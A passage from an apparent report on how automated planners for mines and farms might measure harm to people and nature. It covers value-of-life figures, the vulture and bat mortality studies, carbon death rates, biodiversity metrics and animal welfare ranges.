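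The value assigned to a life differs far more between countries than between agencies. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) values a death in India at $665,000, about a fourteenth of the EPA figure. Poorer people can pay less to avoid a risk, so a method based on willingness to pay gives their lives a lower value. If a company with mines in India and the United States used local values in its robot's planner, the planner would favor sites above poor villages for dangerous dams. Defenders of local values reply that a poor country that spent at American rates on dam safety would have less left for clinics, where the same money saves more people. That is a sound reason for a government to use local values when spending its own citizens' money, but it does little to justify a foreign company using them to decide whom to endanger.

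For deaths within the United States, agencies value a poor American's life the same as a rich one's. *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2025) explains that for deaths abroad from American carbon emissions, the EPA in 2023 scaled the value to income in the country where the death occurs. The same year, the White House budget office allowed agencies to use income weighting, which gives a dollar more weight when a poor person loses it.

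An executive order of January 31, 2025 ended that permission by directing the budget office to revoke the 2023 guidance and restore the 2003 version. In January 2026 the EPA, in its analysis for a rule on gas turbines, stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses caused by fine particles and ozone, saying its estimates were too uncertain. It did not lower the value of a statistical life, but it no longer applied that value to these deaths. In a comparison of costs and benefits, a death with no money value counts as zero, while the cost of controlling the pollution still counts in full. A programmer who leaves a field blank because the number is uncertain makes the same mistake, since the robot's planner will treat the blank as no harm.

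### Which facts about the victims should count

Supporters of counting life-years argue that death is bad because of what it takes away, and that it takes more from a child of five than from someone of eighty-five. The health economist Alan Williams added an argument from fairness, that the older person has already had a "fair innings". Opponents answer that each person has only one life, and that an old woman who wants to go on living has as strong a claim not to be killed as anyone. In the early 2000s, the EPA tried a compromise by valuing the lives of people over 70 at 37% less in some analyses. Critics called this the "senior death discount", and the agency dropped it in 2003. Age also matters when comparing causes of death, because heat kills mostly older people and hunger often kills small children.

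**Prior health.** QALYs and DALYs can give different results when the victim already had an illness or disability. Suppose two villagers each have 40 years left, one in full health and the other with a disability that gives her a quality weight of 0.6. Measured in QALYs, her death is a loss of 24 and her neighbour's is a loss of 40. In DALYs as analysts normally calculate them, each death is a loss of 40, because years of life lost take no account of the victim's earlier health. The QALY result follows if the aim is to produce as much healthy life as possible. The philosopher John Harris called it double jeopardy, since she is unlucky enough to have the disability and then her death counts for less because of it. His objection seems decisive for a planner that allocates danger rather than medical treatment, because a company should not be able to improve its score by building above a care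 home.

**Livelihood and displacement.** Human loss, as defined here, excludes the loss of fields or homes unless it also makes people ill. One reason to measure these losses anyway is that victims often complain about them most. But if they are measured in the same unit as deaths, enough small losses will outweigh a life, as the 1,000 WELLBYs did. A planner can avoid this by reporting displacement on a separate line, though somebody must then weigh the two lines by judgment.

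**Consent to the risk.** A driller who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has agreed to some risk, but the villagers below the dam have not agreed to theirs. Many people think an imposed risk is worse than a chosen one of the same size, because choosing one's own risks is part of running one's own life. A sceptic can point out that the driller may have had no other job to choose, and that his death would be just as great a loss to his children. Analysts also estimate the value of a statistical life largely from the pay of people like the driller, then apply it to people like the villagers, who were not paid to accept the risk. Designers who care about consent might give imposed risks more weight or cap the risk to any one person.

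**Identified and statistical victims.** A mining company will spend millions to rescue one trapped miner but refuse to spend the same on a ventilation system that would save several. The economist Thomas Schelling described this pattern in 1968, observing that people send money for a sick girl whose name they know but not for hospital equipment that would prevent deaths among strangers. One defence is that the trapped miner faces almost certain death, while each worker who would benefit from ventilation faces only a small chance of it, so none of them has as strong a complaint. But if there are enough workers, some will die, and each of those deaths will be as complete as the miner's would be. No one will ever be able to name the people killed by pollution, so a planner that gave weight only to identifiable people would ignore nearly all of them.

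### Deaths that reach people through nature

The deaths discussed so far resulted fairly directly from something a machine or its owner did. Damage to other species can also kill people, and economists have recently tried to count those deaths.

#### India's vultures

India may once have had more than 50 million vultures, which live entirely on dead animals. A flock can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes. After a patent on the painkiller diclofenac expired in the early 1990s, cheap versions appeared, and farmers began giving the drug to their cattle in 1994. It was harmless to people and cows, but vultures that fed on treated carcasses died of kidney failure within weeks. Over 95% of India's vultures disappeared in a few years. Carcasses then rotted in the open or in rivers. Feral dogs and rats took the vultures' place, but they carry disease and leave much of the flesh behind.

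Nobody had counted the vultures in each district before they died, so Frank and Sudarshan used maps of the birds' ranges to separate districts that had suited them well from districts that had not. They then compared how death rates changed in each group after 1994. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that death rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel if the vultures had lived. The rates did so between 1988 and 1993, but then diverged. From 2000 to 2005, the districts that had suited vultures well had 0.48 more deaths per 1,000 people each year than the comparison predicts, an increase of 4.7%. Frank and Sudarshan translate this into 104,386 extra deaths a year, valued at $69.4 billion using the Indian value of a statistical life.

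Other evidence supports the explanation. Sales of rabies vaccine climbed steeply after 1996, and bacteria from faeces more than doubled in water near towns in the affected districts. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A draft by Frank and Sudarshan (2022) put the rise at 9.2%. The published figure comes from 153 districts with complete records. When Frank and Sudarshan used 324 districts and allowed for separate trends in each state, the estimate fell to about half or less and became imprecise, though in urban areas it held up at roughly 0.6 per 1,000. They relate the annual total to a population of 430 million, but 0.48 per 1,000 of that population is about 206,000 deaths, almost twice the total they give. Their total may be lower because many of those people lived in districts with few vultures. A planner that used the total should treat it as uncertain by at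 least a factor of two.

#### North America's bats

The bat study is closer to the locust decision. In 2006 a fungus, probably introduced by accident from Europe, began killing hibernating bats in New York State. The disease, white-nose syndrome, wakes bats in winter when they have nothing to eat, and by 2010 it had killed an average of 73% of the bats in infected populations. Bats eat crop pests, so Frank expected farmers to replace them with chemicals. The disease reached 245 of the 1,185 counties he followed. He compared those counties, before and after it arrived, with counties it had not reached.

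Insecticide use rose by 31.1% in the affected counties. Infant deaths from internal causes, which exclude accidents and homicides, rose by 0.54 per 1,000 births, or 7.9%. Frank calculated that this came to 1,334 extra infant deaths by 2017. Deaths from accidents and homicides did not change, as expected if a chemical caused the increase.

In *Bats, bugs, and babies*, Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025) reject Frank's conclusion. Several of them work on pesticide safety at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. They object that Frank linked the bat disease to insecticide use and to infant deaths, but never tested whether insecticide use was linked to infant deaths. The data cover counties rather than families, so they cannot show that the babies who died had been exposed. Most of the single-year estimates for infant deaths are also compatible with no effect, and the estimates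 become statistically significant only when Frank groups the years in pairs. In a supplementary calculation based on actual bat losses, a typical county's loss of 100,000 bats raised infant mortality by 0.007 per 1,000, a tiny fraction of the main estimate.

The objection about the missing test matters less than it may seem, at least for a planner. If the disease spread more or less at random and infant deaths rose wherever it arrived, then losing the bats caused deaths by some route. The obvious route is insecticide. Another is poverty, since crop revenue fell by 28.9% in the same counties, although Frank reports that economic conditions do not explain the deaths. The statistical objections are more serious, because they bear on whether infant deaths rose at all. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that farmers sprayed more, but only suggestive evidence that babies died as a result. This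 matters for the locust system because insecticide that kills insect-eating birds or bats this year may lead to more spraying in later years, and this year's forecast will not include the people at risk then.

#### Deaths per tonne of carbon

Mines and farms also kill people by warming the climate, and a planner can estimate these deaths using a rate per tonne of carbon dioxide. In *The mortality cost of carbon*, Bressler (2021) added temperature-related deaths to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, and estimated how many more people would die by 2100 if the world emitted one more tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020. The central estimate was 0.000226 deaths, or one death per 4,434 tonnes, which is roughly what three and a half Americans emit in their lifetimes. The low estimate is negative, meaning that extra warming would prevent more deaths from cold than it caused from heat.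 The central estimate assumes 4.1 °C of warming. If the world holds warming to 2.4 °C, the rate falls to one death per 9,318 tonnes, because extra warming kills more people when the world is already hotter.

In the 2025 paper, Bressler used newer models, ran them to 2300 and allowed for people becoming less vulnerable to heat as they grow richer. The paper estimated one death per 7,309 tonnes, with half of the deaths in the first hundred years. If people stay as vulnerable as they are now, the estimate is one death per 2,542 tonnes. Both papers leave out deaths from storms, droughts and conflict.

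In *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions*, Baldassare, Lute and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of reasoning to company pledges. They estimated that if 3,084 companies kept their pledges, they would prevent over 4.4 million temperature-related deaths by 2100, and more than 92% of the companies would each save at least one life. However, many companies have already missed their targets. The estimate also does not independently confirm Bressler's rate, because the formula that converts warming into deaths comes partly from his earlier work.

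A rate like this can change which option looks more dangerous. Suppose the valley site is further from the pit, and the longer haul adds 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 20 years. Those 20,000 tonnes would cause 2.7 expected deaths at a rate of one per 7,309 tonnes, or nearly 8 at one per 2,542. Using the earlier numbers, the dam above the village causes 0.2 expected deaths. By this count, the valley site is deadlier, even though it "endangers nobody directly". The deaths would be spread over centuries and occur mostly in other countries. Bressler places 83% of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and ProPublica, reporting on his work, puts the US share at 1% at most.

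Because the deaths are so unevenly spread, the money value of the harm depends heavily on how analysts price poor people's lives. Bressler calculated the social cost of carbon, the total harm from one more tonne in dollars, in four ways, with the same deaths each time:

| How lives and incomes are valued | Social cost per tonne |
|---|---|
| Lives in proportion to national income (EPA, 2023) | $237 |
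| Every life at the same global average | $380 |
| Losses weighted by how much a dollar matters to the person | $3,567 |
| The same, with extra weight for the worse off | $11,839 |

The last two figures are in dollars of an average American's income, which makes them larger. Even so, the choice between these methods changes the result by a factor of 50, while the dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over how to discount the future changes it by a factor of 4. The victims' ages also affect the result. The Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change* puts the mortality cost alone at $36.60 per ton when the valuation accounts for age.

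### Does harming the biosphere always harm humans?

If every injury to nature eventually killed or sickened people, a planner who measured human loss thoroughly would not need to measure ecological harm separately. Korecki (2024), in *Biospheric AI*, defends a similar thesis: "Harming the biosphere harms humans." He compares people to an organ and the biosphere to the body. Because an organ depends on the rest of the body, damage elsewhere eventually reaches it. He therefore argues that an AI that must not harm humans must not harm the biosphere either, a conclusion that even someone who cares only about people should accept.

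The carbon studies fit the thesis well because warming affects everyone. The vulture study fits equally well because people depended on the birds without noticing, and nothing replaced them.

But India could have replaced the vultures. Frank and Sudarshan estimate that a national network of carcass incinerators would cost about $768 million a year, roughly a ninetieth of their figure for the deaths. If the government had built a network that worked, far fewer people would have died, even without the vultures. Farmers who lost bats did have a substitute, insecticide, and if Frank is right, the insecticide caused the deaths that followed and a safer substitute would have prevented them. López-Hoffman, Wiederholt and colleagues (2014), in *Market Forces and Technological Substitutes Cause Fluctuations*, found that technology also changes the value of bats' pest control in cotton fields. So how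 many people die when a species is lost depends partly on whether people have the technology and money to replace what it did.

Other environmental losses cause no human deaths, as far as anyone can tell. If the valley's wetland held the only population of a small flightless beetle, no town drank its water, and its mud stored little carbon, burying it would make the beetle extinct without leaving any villager worse off. Some damage to other species even saves lives. Health workers have almost wiped out the Guinea worm, a parasite that grows inside people, and nobody expects its extinction to harm us.

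Korecki could reply that these are not harms to the biosphere in his sense. He accepts that organisms die all the time without harming the whole, and he reserves "harm" for cutting natural cycles or destroying systems beyond their power to recover. That makes the thesis much more plausible, but it is then little help in deciding what to do about a single wetland, which is the sort of decision a mine planner makes. Elsewhere he describes harm to the biosphere, in the most general sense, as harm to one of its constituents. On that reading the thesis covers the wetland, but the beetle example refutes it. The organ analogy has the same weakness, since people live long lives without an appendix or a second kidney.

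The estimate might miss some human deaths. Nobody in 1993 would have predicted that a cattle painkiller would lead to human deaths, and a planner would have entered zero. This is a good argument for caution about species whose role is poorly understood, but it does not show that every ecological loss leads to human deaths. Those who think that only people matter can accept the result and give the beetle no weight, but anyone who gives it moral standing, or values its species for its own sake, will need a separate measure of ecological loss.

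### Counting each loss once

Using separate columns for people and nature makes it easy to enter the same loss twice. The simplest safeguard is to trace each effect to whoever or whatever it harms and enter it only there. If a bulldozer destroys a wetland that filtered a town's water and the townspeople fall ill, their illness goes in the human column and the lost filtering is not entered separately. The deaths of the wetland's frogs, if they count, go in the ecological column. Listing both harms is not double counting, because the frogs and the townspeople are different victims.

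Economists have a similar rule for nature's services. The OECD's *Ecosystem services and biodiversity* distinguishes final services, which benefit people directly, from intermediate services, which help produce them. Pollination is intermediate when its benefit reaches people as food. If a locust system added the value of bees' pollination to that of the crop they pollinated, it would count part of the harvest twice. It would count that part a third time if it also listed the hunger that follows a failed harvest.

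A planner needs to take more care with figures from other sources, because they may already include deaths. In recent models, deaths make up 50% to 80% of the social cost of carbon by the EPA's method, so a planner that charged a truck fleet for its carbon and then added Bressler's deaths per tonne would count most of the harm twice. Bressler's 2021 model also has a small overlap, because he added his new estimate of deaths to the existing damage in DICE, a little under 5% of which was already attributed to deaths. The OECD chapter cites a value of $12,392 per hectare for mangroves in Thailand, which covers fuelwood, fish habitat and protection from storms. Before adding drownings to that figure, a planner would have to find out whether the storm component includes them or covers only damaged buildings.

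Analysts also need to separate a loss from the cost of preventing it. When its vultures disappeared, India could pay for incinerators or suffer the deaths, so adding the full cost of the incinerators to the full death toll would count the same harm twice. When prevention works only in part, analysts should count its cost and the deaths that still occur. The Climate Impact Lab, for example, projects that adaptation will cut the death rate from heat and cold by 29%, from 104 per 100,000, and adds the cost of adapting, equivalent to 11 deaths per 100,000, to the remaining rate.

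Units can overlap too. A worker's illness lowers his life satisfaction, so a planner that counts it in both DALYs and WELLBYs counts most of the harm twice. It also double-counts a death if it records 40 lost life-years and then adds the value of a statistical life.

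## Measuring damage to ecosystems and other living things

No unit of ecological loss is as widely accepted as the life-year is for loss of human life. Some methods count species, some score areas of land or sea, and others estimate how much individual animals can suffer. The right method depends on what the planner values for its own sake. For example, a company that values only sentient animals has little use for a count of plant species, except to help predict how those animals will fare.

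### Missing species, area and time

Life cycle assessment adds up the environmental effects of a product from the mine to the scrapheap. Its most common measure of damage to nature is the disappeared fraction, the share of species expected to be missing from an area because of some pressure on it. Analysts multiply this by the size of the area and the duration of the damage:

biodiversity hectare-years lost = disappeared fraction × hectares × years

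If insecticide removes a fifth of the species from 500 hectares for three years, the loss is 0.2 × 500 × 3 = 300 biodiversity hectare-years. If a mine buries a 40-hectare wetland for 50 years and removes all its species, the loss is 1 × 40 × 50 = 2,000 biodiversity hectare-years.

Damage often fades as species return, so the calculation has to account for recovery. *A Global LCIA Framework for Quantifying Seabed Damage* (Anderson, Tveit and colleagues, 2026) assumes that species return at a steady rate, which makes the average loss during recovery half of the initial loss. It uses typical recovery times of about 3 years for sand and 18.5 years for rock or reef. Dredging removes everything, so its initial loss is 1. Dredging ten hectares of sand would therefore cause a loss of 1 × 10 × 3 × 0.5 = 15 hectare-years, compared with about 93 for ten hectares of reef. The full method also adjusts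 for depth and for the supply of organisms that could recolonise the site, and it divides by the area of the surrounding marine region.

Predicting the disappeared fraction before anyone sprays is harder than doing the multiplication. Willems and Schumacher's *Important impact assessment developments of 2025* reports some encouraging evidence from Dutch fresh waters, where the observed loss of species rose almost one for one with the predicted toxicity of chemical mixtures. The same may not hold for insects in a dry field.

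### From local loss to extinction

A marsh might lose a heron that nests on three continents or a frog that lives nowhere else, and the local disappeared fraction would be the same. Verones, Kuipers and colleagues (2022), in *Global extinction probabilities of terrestrial, freshwater, and marine species groups*, correct for this by multiplying the local loss by a "global extinction probability". Despite its name, this number is not the chance that a species dies out. It is a region's share of a whole group of species, such as amphibians, with extra weight for threatened ones. The calculation has three steps:

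1. For each species, find the share of its worldwide range that lies in the region.
2. Multiply that share by a threat weight, which rises from 1 for a species of least concern to 8 for a critically endangered one.
3. Add up the results and divide by the threat weights of all the species in the group, wherever they live.

Suppose the group has only three species. An endangered frog, with a weight of 6, lives only in the valley's region. A common toad, with a weight of 1, has 1% of its range there, and a common newt, also with a weight of 1, lives elsewhere. The region's score is (1 × 6 + 0.01 × 1 + 0 × 1) ÷ 8 = 0.75. Without the frog, it would be 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005. The scores of all regions add up to 1, which represents the loss of the whole group.

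The most prominent method that uses these scores is GLAM, which appeared in October 2024. More than 200 researchers developed it for the Life Cycle Initiative, which the UN Environment Programme hosts. *Important impact assessment developments of 2023 and 2024*, by Willems and Schumacher, reports that GLAM applies the scores to every kind of ecological harm it covers, including land use, climate change and toxic chemicals. A mine planner can therefore measure the damage from burying a marsh and from polluting a river in the same unit.

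The threat weights are a value choice, and Verones and colleagues call the available scales arbitrary. On the scale they chose, a critically endangered species counts as much as 8 species of least concern. On two other scales, it counts as much as 5 or 10,000. They expect the worldwide pattern to be similar on all of these scales, but the choice of scale can change a close local decision. If one valley has a critically endangered plant and another has six plants of least concern, each with the same share of its range at stake, the first valley counts for more at 8 to 1. At 5 to 1, the second does.

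Software can also miscalculate damage by doing the arithmetic in the wrong order. Lithuania, for example, spans two ecological regions. To find the effect of flooding a square metre of natural land there, an analyst should average the local losses and then multiply by the country's score. Multiplying region by region and then averaging gives an answer nearly 19 times too high, and the software would not report an error.

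### Dutch biodiversity points

Dutch planners have assessed roads, dams and water projects with a simpler formula for over a decade, as described by Bos and Ruijs (2021), in *Quantifying the Non-Use Value of Biodiversity in Cost–Benefit Analysis*:

biodiversity points = area × quality × scarcity weight

An ecosystem's score is its area in hectares multiplied by its quality and a scarcity weight. Quality is the share of its characteristic species that are still present, from 0 to 1. The scarcity weight is higher for ecosystems with more threatened species: 2.4 for salt marsh, 1.2 for nutrient-poor peatland and 0.4 for farm grassland. A 300-hectare marsh beside the Afsluitdijk dam has a quality of 0.54 and a weight of 1.6, so it scores 300 × 0.54 × 1.6 = 259 points. Adding 100 hectares of such marsh would gain 86 points but lose the 46 points of the shallow open water it would replace.

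The points proved useful when the government renovated the dam. A "green" design with natural banks would have gained 1,600 points for €550 million, while a passage for fish would have gained 1,500 for €10 million. The cabinet chose the fish passage, although the version it eventually approved cost €35 million. The points also helped reveal a weak valuation of three peatland areas. Consultants had assumed, with no real basis, that each household would pay €5 a year for better peatland. Their money values hardly differed between two plans for raising the water level, while the points differed clearly. This is evidence against careless surveys more than against using money as a measure.

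Bos and Ruijs compare the points with QALYs, but the points normally cover a single year, so a planner has to add the duration. The formula also treats area, quality and scarcity as perfect substitutes, so 200 hectares at half quality score the same as 100 intact hectares, even if a bird species needs the intact marsh to breed. And because the formula is linear, cutting a marsh into ten pieces doesn't lower the score until species start to disappear from the pieces.

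### Vigour, organisation and resilience

Those who care about the marsh as a working system may want a measure that does not start from a list of species. In 1992 the ecological economist Robert Costanza proposed an index of ecosystem health:

health = vigour × organisation × resilience

Vigour is the system's activity, which ecologists often measure by the rate of plant growth. Organisation covers the variety of species and the links between them, and resilience is the ability to recover from a shock. Each is scored against a reference marsh, and health is the product of the three scores. A site with 0.9 for vigour, 0.8 for organisation and 0.7 for resilience therefore has a health of 0.50. If fertiliser from nearby fields then raises vigour to 1.5 by feeding algae, while organisation falls to 0.5 and resilience to 0.6, health only drops to 0.45, because the rise in vigour offsets most of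 the damage to the other two.

A designer could cap vigour at 1, which would lower the polluted marsh's score to 0.30. Resilience is a bigger difficulty, because the direct way to measure it is to disturb the marsh and wait to see how it recovers. An ecologist can use the index without accepting that a marsh has a welfare.

### How much can an animal suffer?

None of these measures accounts for pain. If a spray killed half the birds in a district without eliminating any species, the disappeared fraction of species would stay at zero. People who give moral standing to sentient animals would consider that a serious omission.

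The best-known attempt to fill it is Rethink Priorities' *Welfare range estimates*, from a project that the philosopher Bob Fischer led at this research organisation between 2021 and 2022. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst it can feel at one moment, with the human range set at 1. If a pig's range is 0.5, the distance between its worst agony and its greatest pleasure is half the human distance. Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers worked from indirect evidence:

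1. They assumed hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences.
2. They searched the scientific literature for over 90 traits, such as play or anxiety-like behaviour, in 11 farmed species.
3. They built several models of how such traits might relate to the intensity of experience.
4. They ran thousands of simulations that varied the model and the uncertain traits, and reduced each result by the chance that the animal feels nothing at all.

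*Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes the simulations, which estimated the chance of sentience for 18 kinds of organism. The resulting ranges are very wide:

| Animal | Median welfare range | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Honeybee | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
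| Black soldier fly | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The medians partly reflect how much scientists have studied each animal. A trait that nobody has looked for in carp cannot raise the carp's score, and Rethink Priorities suspected that fish scored below pigs and chickens largely for this reason. Fischer later published revised figures in a book, with higher values for shrimp and black soldier flies and no values for insect larvae such as silkworms.

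Critics dispute the models more than the data. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so if welfare ranges were proportional to neurons, the bee's would be about 0.00001, some 6,000 times smaller than the median. There is no strong evidence that intensity of feeling depends on either neuron count or how many traits on a list an animal has. A small brain might produce pain as sharp as a large one. Someone who rejects hedonism and thinks that friendships and plans also make a life go well will probably put the human range further above other animals'.

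### When insects dominate the total

Suppose the drones poison 50 million locusts, 2 million bees and 5,000 birds, and that each animal suffers for the same length of time and equally badly for its kind. Multiplying the number of animals in each group by their welfare range shows how the harm is divided among the groups. Locusts have no published range, so the table uses the silkworm's for them and the chicken's for wild birds.

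| Victims | Number | Median range | Human equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locusts | 50,000,000 | 0.002 | 100,000 |
| Bees | 2,000,000 | 0.071 | 142,000 |
| Birds | 5,000 | 0.332 | 1,660 |

Insects account for over 99% of the total, so a system that used these medians could almost ignore the birds. At the 5th percentile, however, the insects count for nothing and only the birds matter. Using the 95th percentile for locusts alone raises their contribution to the total from 100,000 to 3.65 million. The answer to a practical question about spraying therefore depends almost entirely on a number that is uncertain by more than a factor of thirty.

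Whether spraying harms or benefits locusts overall is also uncertain. Locusts that escape the spray may starve, be eaten, or leave millions of young, most of which die within days. Killing the swarm early could reduce overall suffering if most of those lives contain more suffering than pleasure, but if they are mildly good, spraying destroys something of value as well as causing pain.

Farms raise the same problem on a larger scale. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the current state of evidence for farmed insect sentience* (2023) estimates that farms kill or sell 1 to 1.2 trillion insects each year, and recommends assuming that insects are sentient until evidence shows otherwise. At the black soldier fly's median welfare range of 0.013, a trillion insects amount to 13 billion human equivalents, more than the number of people alive, although each insect lives for only weeks. A hectare of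 soil can contain tens of billions of nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons each. Even with a welfare range of one millionth, they would outweigh all the other animals on the farm, and a weeding robot would have to set its ploughing depth to suit them.

This may show that something has gone wrong, as many people believe, but large numbers are not in themselves a mistake, since a million people in pain is worse than one. A designer who leaves out nematodes because they are so unlikely to be sentient has set a cut-off, and should record where it is and whether bees fall above or below it.

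### Which features should count

The number of species is the obvious thing to measure for those who value species or ecosystems. It is easy to explain and has the most data, but it can rise when a place gets worse. If a mine road lets weeds, rats and town pigeons into a valley, the number of species may go up while native marsh birds decline.

Weighting by rarity counts damage more heavily when it affects species and habitats that can't be replaced from elsewhere. Weighting by evolutionary distinctness also gives more weight to species with few close living relatives. *Amborella*, a shrub from New Caledonia, is the only living member of its order, so its extinction would end a much longer separate evolutionary history than the loss of one of the thousands of grass species. Holmes Rolston's argument about lines of descent supports this kind of weighting.

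A species' function is what it does for other species. India's vultures would have scored highly on a measure of function, even while they were common, if anyone had understood their role. A rare orchid that no insect depends on would score almost nothing, so someone who thinks extinction is bad in itself also needs another measure.

Naturalness, or intactness, compares a place with its condition before people changed it. The measure suits those who, like Robert Elliot, value an unbroken natural history. But it works badly for old hay meadows, which are full of flowers because of centuries of mowing and would turn into scrub if the mowing stopped.

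Public opinion offers one way to choose among these features. In *Biodiversity metrics, public preferences, and the cost-based approach*, Balmford, Bateman and colleagues (2022) asked a representative sample of 996 people in the UK to choose which of two imaginary sites to conserve. They described each site by its birds and told participants they would never be able to visit, so that the prospect of a trip would not affect their choices. Each person made 16 choices, plus four that tested whether their answers were consistent. About nine in ten passed each test. People cared about extinction risk, the number of species and evolutionary distinctness, although the last of these was new to most of them. They cared much less about intactness, population size or area of habitat.

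The researchers then tested how often simple rules led to the same choices as the public's average preferences. Always choosing the site with the lower extinction risk did so 81% of the time, and always choosing the site with more species did so 67% of the time. Rules based on intactness did little better than picking at random. The paper gives the effect of a 1% change in extinction risk as both 12 and 15 percentage points, so its ranking of the features is more trustworthy than its exact figures.

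The 81% result does not show support for GLAM's approach, although both concern extinction. GLAM gives more weight to a place with many threatened species, because more would be lost with it, whereas participants preferred to conserve the site where fewer species were expected to die out, perhaps because they thought the money would be better spent there. The result also casts some doubt on the Dutch points, whose quality term is a form of intactness. But participants had only a short explanation of each feature, and an ecologist could fairly reply that intactness matters for its effects over decades, which this kind of survey does not convey. More generally, *Why it matters how biodiversity is measured in environmental valuation studies* describes how economists keep their measures simple so that the public can understand them, and may leave out what conservation scientists consider important.

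One pair of sites from the British study shows how much depends on the choice.

| Feature | Site A | Site B | Better site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 50 | 200 | B |
| Species expected to go extinct within 1,000 years | 5% | 10% | A |
| Average population now, compared with before humans | 200 of 400 | 50 of 56 | B |
| Natural habitat now, compared with before humans | 250 of 2,500 hectares | 500 of 1,000 hectares | B |
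| Time since the birds' last common ancestor | 75 million years | 25 million years | A |

A planner that counts species protects B, and one that minimises extinction risk protects A. Based on the average preferences that Balmford and colleagues estimated, only about 52% of people would be expected to choose A.

### Compared with what, and for how long?

Every figure for ecological loss compares the damaged place with some other state of it. Suppose the valley's wetland covers 40 hectares and still has 54% of the species it would have if intact. Compared with today's marsh, burying it loses all 40 hectares' worth each year. Compared with an intact marsh, burying it loses the remaining 54%, or 21.6 hectares' worth a year. If farm drainage would have dried the marsh out steadily over the next 30 years anyway, the mine is responsible for only 21.6 × 30 × 0.5 = 324 hectare-years in total.

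Each of these baselines is useful but open to abuse. Comparing with the intact state steers mines towards land that is already damaged, but it also rewards an owner who lets a marsh decay before applying for a permit. Forecasting what would have happened without the mine isolates the mine's harm, but a company can commission a pessimistic forecast to make that harm look smaller. The Dutch peatland projects owed much of their high score to slowing a rapid decline caused by drought. They would presumably have scored lower if the baseline had assumed that the peat would stay as it was.

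*The environmental impacts of deep-sea mining* (Glover, Arias and colleagues, 2026) found that numbers of small seabed animals vary more from year to year than scientists had thought, so a fall after mining may be natural. Researchers can distinguish natural change from mining damage by sampling several disturbed and undisturbed sites before and after the disturbance, but only three of the 12 seabed mining experiments reviewed did so.

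The time horizon can reverse the ranking of two options. For example, one option might destroy 10 hectares permanently, while another strips 60 hectares that then recover steadily over 40 years. The table gives each option's loss in biodiversity hectare-years.

| Period counted | Ten hectares lost permanently | 60 hectares that recover |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 200 | 900 |
| 100 years | 1,000 | 1,200 |
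| 500 years | 5,000 | 1,200 |
| No end date, discounted at 2% a year | about 500 | about 940 |

The permanent loss becomes the larger one after 120 years. Discounting, which gives losses less weight the later they fall, prevents that from ever happening. The Dutch government in effect discounts nature's benefits at 2% a year, because it assumes that nature will become more valuable as it gets scarcer. At that rate, a hectare lost permanently counts as only about 50 hectare-years. Economists discount money partly because it can earn interest in the meantime, but it is less clear why a frog in 2126 should matter less than a frog today if frogs matter for their own sake.

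A planner can at least avoid relying on a single time horizon. ReCiPe, a widely used life cycle method, offers three settings, which cover 20, 100 and 1,000 years for climate change. Willems and Schumacher report new advice to begin every assessment with all three.

### Measuring irreversibility

An average can hide the difference between a slow recovery and a permanent loss. Suppose a stripped marsh has a 90% chance of recovering steadily over 40 years and a 10% chance of never recovering. Over 500 years, the expected loss per hectare is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 500 = 68 hectare-years, of which 50 come from the chance of permanent loss. A planner that used only the typical recovery time would report 20. The planner should therefore store the probability of permanent loss separately, for the same reason that it keeps the chance of a dam failure separate from the death toll.

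Extinction is the clearest permanent loss. Verones and colleagues point out that a bird species that disappears from one valley may return from the next, but not if none are left anywhere. They recommend reporting local and global losses side by side, since the local figure shows how the ecosystem is likely to function and the global figure shows what the world could lose for good.

Deep-sea mining shows why area is a poor measure of damage to ecosystems. Companies hope to collect nodules, which are metal-rich lumps on the Pacific floor. Glover and colleagues estimate that one nodule mine would cover about 8,500 square kilometres in 20 years, roughly the size of Crete. The world's active hydrothermal vents, where hot, mineral-rich water feeds animals that mostly live nowhere else, cover less than 50 square kilometres in total. If both places lost the same share of species for the same time,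 a measure based on area would rate the nodule mine as 170 times worse than destroying every vent. Yet the review finds clear evidence that mining vents would probably cause extinctions, while the more common animals of the nodule fields range over thousands of kilometres.

Recovery in the nodule fields is slow. Two months after a test in 2022, the mining tracks had 37% fewer small animals and 32% less diversity. Tracks from a 1979 test were still visible after 44 years. Small animals in the sediment were as numerous as in undisturbed mud nearby, but larger animals were still scarcer where the machine had removed the nodules, which many of them need as a hard surface. Nodules take millions of years to grow, so for those animals the damage is permanent on any human timescale. At another site, off Peru, microbial activity remained low for more than 26 years after researchers ploughed the seabed.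 Anderson and colleagues use a typical recovery time of under a year for mud, before adjusting for depth. Their method covers coastal and shelf seas but leaves out the open ocean for lack of data, so a programmer who applied it to a nodule mine would get a precise but badly misleading answer.

### What the measures leave out

The extinction scores cover 98,212 species, including nearly all birds, mammals and amphibians. The only insects covered are dragonflies and damselflies, and the animals and fungi that live in soil are missing because nobody has mapped their ranges. This is a particular problem for farm robots, since insecticide and ploughing act mainly on insects and soil life. A score based on birds and plants may not reflect harm to the missing groups, because studies find that different groups often respond differently to the same change in land use.

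In the nodule fields, most of the diversity consists of rare species that scientists have found only once or a few times. Glover and colleagues explain that nobody can tell whether such an animal lives only at that spot or whether sampling has missed it elsewhere. The extinction formula requires a range map, so a species without one counts as zero, just as deaths do when an agency declines to put a value on them. A planner could instead assign unknown species the average score of their known relatives, or report how much of the local life it could not assess.

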